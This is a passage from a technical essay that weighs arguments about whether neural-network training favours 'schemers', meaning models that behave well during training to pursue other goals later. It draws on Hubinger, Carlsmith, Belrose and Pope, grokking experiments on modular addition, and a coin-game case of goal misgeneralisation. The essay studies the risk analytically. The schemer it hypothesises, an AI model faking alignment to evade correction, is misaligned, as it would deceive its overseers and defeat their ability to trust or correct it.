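Hubinger calls a model "simple" if the algorithm in its weights takes little code to write down. A schemer also has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. In Hubinger's account, this takes extra computation but no extra code, so a bias towards fast algorithms would count against scheming. Hubinger doubts that this bias will be strong, because developers keep building larger models that can do more computation. In one experiment, the smallest networks that fitted their training data generalised worst.

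This argument assumes that separate training runs reach much the same solution. Hubinger cites grokking as evidence, because the networks eventually settle on the exact rule. But the experiments described earlier show that the networks reach the same answers, not that they use the same algorithm. A network's random starting weights can affect which frequencies or irreps it uses. Networks that have learned the whole table give the same answers whichever circuit they use. A schemer and an honest model would agree only during training, so it would matter which algorithm the network had learned.

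### How large is the advantage?

Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small. If a model with a trillion parameters used 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept would take a million parameters, so not representing one of them would save a millionth of the total.

A schemer would save less than that, because it has to understand honesty to imitate it. It could save only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out, so at one bit per parameter the schemer would save at most about 50 parameters.

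Carlsmith compares this saving with the computation needed for extra reasoning. If a model can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to behave well, it loses 0.1% of its computation. Saving a million parameters, which is a generous estimate, would free only 0.0001% of its capacity. Carlsmith therefore expects the lost computation to outweigh the saved parameters, but calls the calculation hazy. A model with memory, for example, might not need to repeat the reasoning each time.

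With an estimate as small as 50 bits, the choice of programming language could also determine which goal has the shorter description and so counts as simpler. As with the addition tables, a difference of a few dozen bits may reflect only that choice. Carlsmith mentions this dependence and says it is unclear when it matters.

The argument also leads to the odd prediction that, if training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal, it might produce a model whose goal was to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

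### Counting arguments and their critics

Many arguments about scheming rely on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. With scheming, many long-term goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, whereas models that behave well without scheming need fairly specific goals.

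Carlsmith argues that scheming deserves substantial weight because it can arise in many ways and there is no strong reason to rule it out. This argument is looser than one that assumes training is equally likely to produce each of these models.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks should never generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of possible functions for this task has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those that fit the examples give wrong answers elsewhere. Grokking is another example. When networks train on 30% of the addition table for p = 113, about 10^18,350 tables agree with every training answer, yet the networks still learn the one correct table.

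Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also reject the simplicity argument. They say one reasonable meaning of "simple" is having a short description in a language that gives likely outcomes short descriptions. Under that definition, simple outcomes are likely by definition, and our intuitions about which goals are simple are not evidence about training. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and avoids it for similar reasons. In a separate comment about the bias of neural networks towards simple functions, Belrose wrote, "I would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity."

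Their essay also parodies the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every input outside its training set, which seems simpler than generalising. Modular addition shows why this is a weak objection if simplicity means description length. For p = 113, a table that is correct on a random 30% of pairs and constant elsewhere takes roughly 11,000 bits to describe, because the description must record which pairs were in the training set. The full addition table can be described in about 7 bits plus a constant, so a preference for short descriptions would favour generalisation. The parody therefore fails to refute the argument about schemers, though this isn't enough to save that argument.

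Replies beneath the essay argue that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. One says we should count weight settings instead of functions, because simpler functions correspond to more settings. Another treats counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument, because a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value and so matches a larger number of complete settings. On this view, both forms predict that networks will generalise.

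Experiments by Mingard, Rees and colleagues give this reply some support, since their random networks were more likely to compute functions with low estimated complexity. But a function with a shorter description need not have more weight settings that compute it. If a network has one-hot inputs and independent random weights, it is exactly as likely to compute any given scrambled addition table as the ordinary one. At p = 71 there are about 2⁹⁹⁷ such tables, so ordinary addition has a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁷. If a program for addition took 100 bits, a prior based on program length would give addition a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

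Training can overcome such a low starting probability, because the other tables give wrong answers to some training pairs. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if schemers outnumbered other models by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 steps of gradient descent could offset this if each step halved that ratio. But schemers give the right answers in training, so gradient descent could select against them only if scheming had some other disadvantage, such as requiring extra reasoning.

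### What do the modular-addition results add?

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "simple".

| Source | What "simple" means | Why training might favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The algorithm takes little code | Real-world data follow simple patterns, so models with this bias generalise better |
| Carlsmith | The algorithm uses few parameters | The model can use the spare parameters to improve its performance elsewhere |
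| Belrose and Pope, in their first definition | The outcome has a short description in a language fitted to likely outcomes | This is true by definition |
| Replies to Belrose and Pope | Many weight settings compute the function | Gradient descent may resemble random sampling from the weights that fit the data |

Weight decay directly penalises the norm of the weights rather than any of these quantities, and the norm can rank functions differently. For example, scrambling the addition table can add about 1,000 bits to its description without changing the norm a quadratic network needs. The claim that training favours functions with shorter descriptions therefore needs a separate argument.

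The norm and the number of parameters can also favour different networks. The two-neuron circuit for addition, for example, has few parameters but a tiny margin. However, Carlsmith expects a bias towards fewer parameters because a model with many tasks can use spare parameters for other tasks, and this reason does not depend on the norm. These experiments do not test it, because a network trained only on modular addition has no other task.

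The estimate of 50 bits for marking a goal illustrates the difference between norm and description length. In a hypothetical network with a separate neuron for each concept, one weight of a given size could make a concept the goal. A program might need more bits to refer to concept number 125,355 than to concept number 15, but the weight would add the same amount to the norm in both cases. If models stored goals in this way, which nobody has shown, a goal with a shorter address would have no advantage under weight decay.

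The modular-addition results do not show whether a small norm favours or disfavours schemers. The networks in these experiments have no goals, and nothing in the task corresponds to behaving well in training in order to act differently later.

### Models that reason in many steps

Large language models may be closer to the looped networks for which Musat proved that norm and program length agree at the optimum, because many of them write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Musat cites earlier proofs that a transformer that does this can perform any computation, even with constant-precision weights. He expects the same agreement in most looped networks that can perform any computation and have enough memory.

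These models also compute functions far more complex than modular addition, and the theorem applies as complexity grows. Description length could therefore predict the norm better in a large reasoning model than in a quadratic network.

Even so, the theorem cannot show which of two trillion-bit programs needs the smaller norm if their lengths differ by only 50 bits, because its formula for the smallest norm is only approximate. At that length, the network that Musat constructs still has about twice as many non-zero weights as the limiting formula gives. The theorem would be more relevant if the intended goal accounted for a large share of the program.

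### Which solution does training select?

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues that small circuits matter for safety because several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, and we don't see which one training selects. Two networks with equally low loss can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Testing them on more examples from the same source as the training data would not reveal the difference.

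One of Levine's open problems for mathematicians concerns a network that learns to combine the elements of a finite group. The network has one hidden layer of fixed width, starts from random Gaussian weights, and trains by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on cross-entropy with weight decay. Training selects a random subset of the group's irreps, which is visible in the network's final outputs, and the problem is to find the probability of each subset from the network's width and the strength of the weight decay. A solution would have to explain the variation between runs that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda recorded.

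For modular addition on the full table, the relabelling symmetry described earlier makes every non-zero frequency equally likely to appear, but it does not determine how many appear or in which combinations. For S5, no relabelling of the group turns one four-dimensional irrep into the other, so one can be more likely to appear than the other.

Another problem concerns the learning coefficient, which is smaller when more of the nearby weight settings fit the data almost as well. Levine considers quadratic networks with at least 2p−1 neurons that fit the full table exactly under squared error. It is not known whether, in a bounded region around a Fourier circuit, every exact fit with the smallest learning coefficient has a single frequency in each active neuron. Theorem 7 answers the corresponding question for the L2,3 norm. For the learning coefficient, the first case to settle is p = 5 with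 nine neurons. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple, as measured by the learning coefficient, without having the readable form of a Fourier circuit.

A third problem does involve something like a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers put it elsewhere. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that randomising the coin's position in a few per cent of training episodes corrected this, and takes it as evidence that networks do not learn just any of the many rules that fit the training data.

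Levine asks for a theory of a one-dimensional version of the game that predicts, from the fraction of episodes with a randomly placed coin, how likely a two-layer network is to move right when the coin is on the left. For linear networks, the answer depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the random starting weights. For non-linear networks of finite width, the problem is unsolved even with two hidden neurons. This game is closer to the debate about scheming than modular addition is, because the two rules the network could learn have different goals, moving right and reaching the coin. However, neither rule involves deceiving the trainer.
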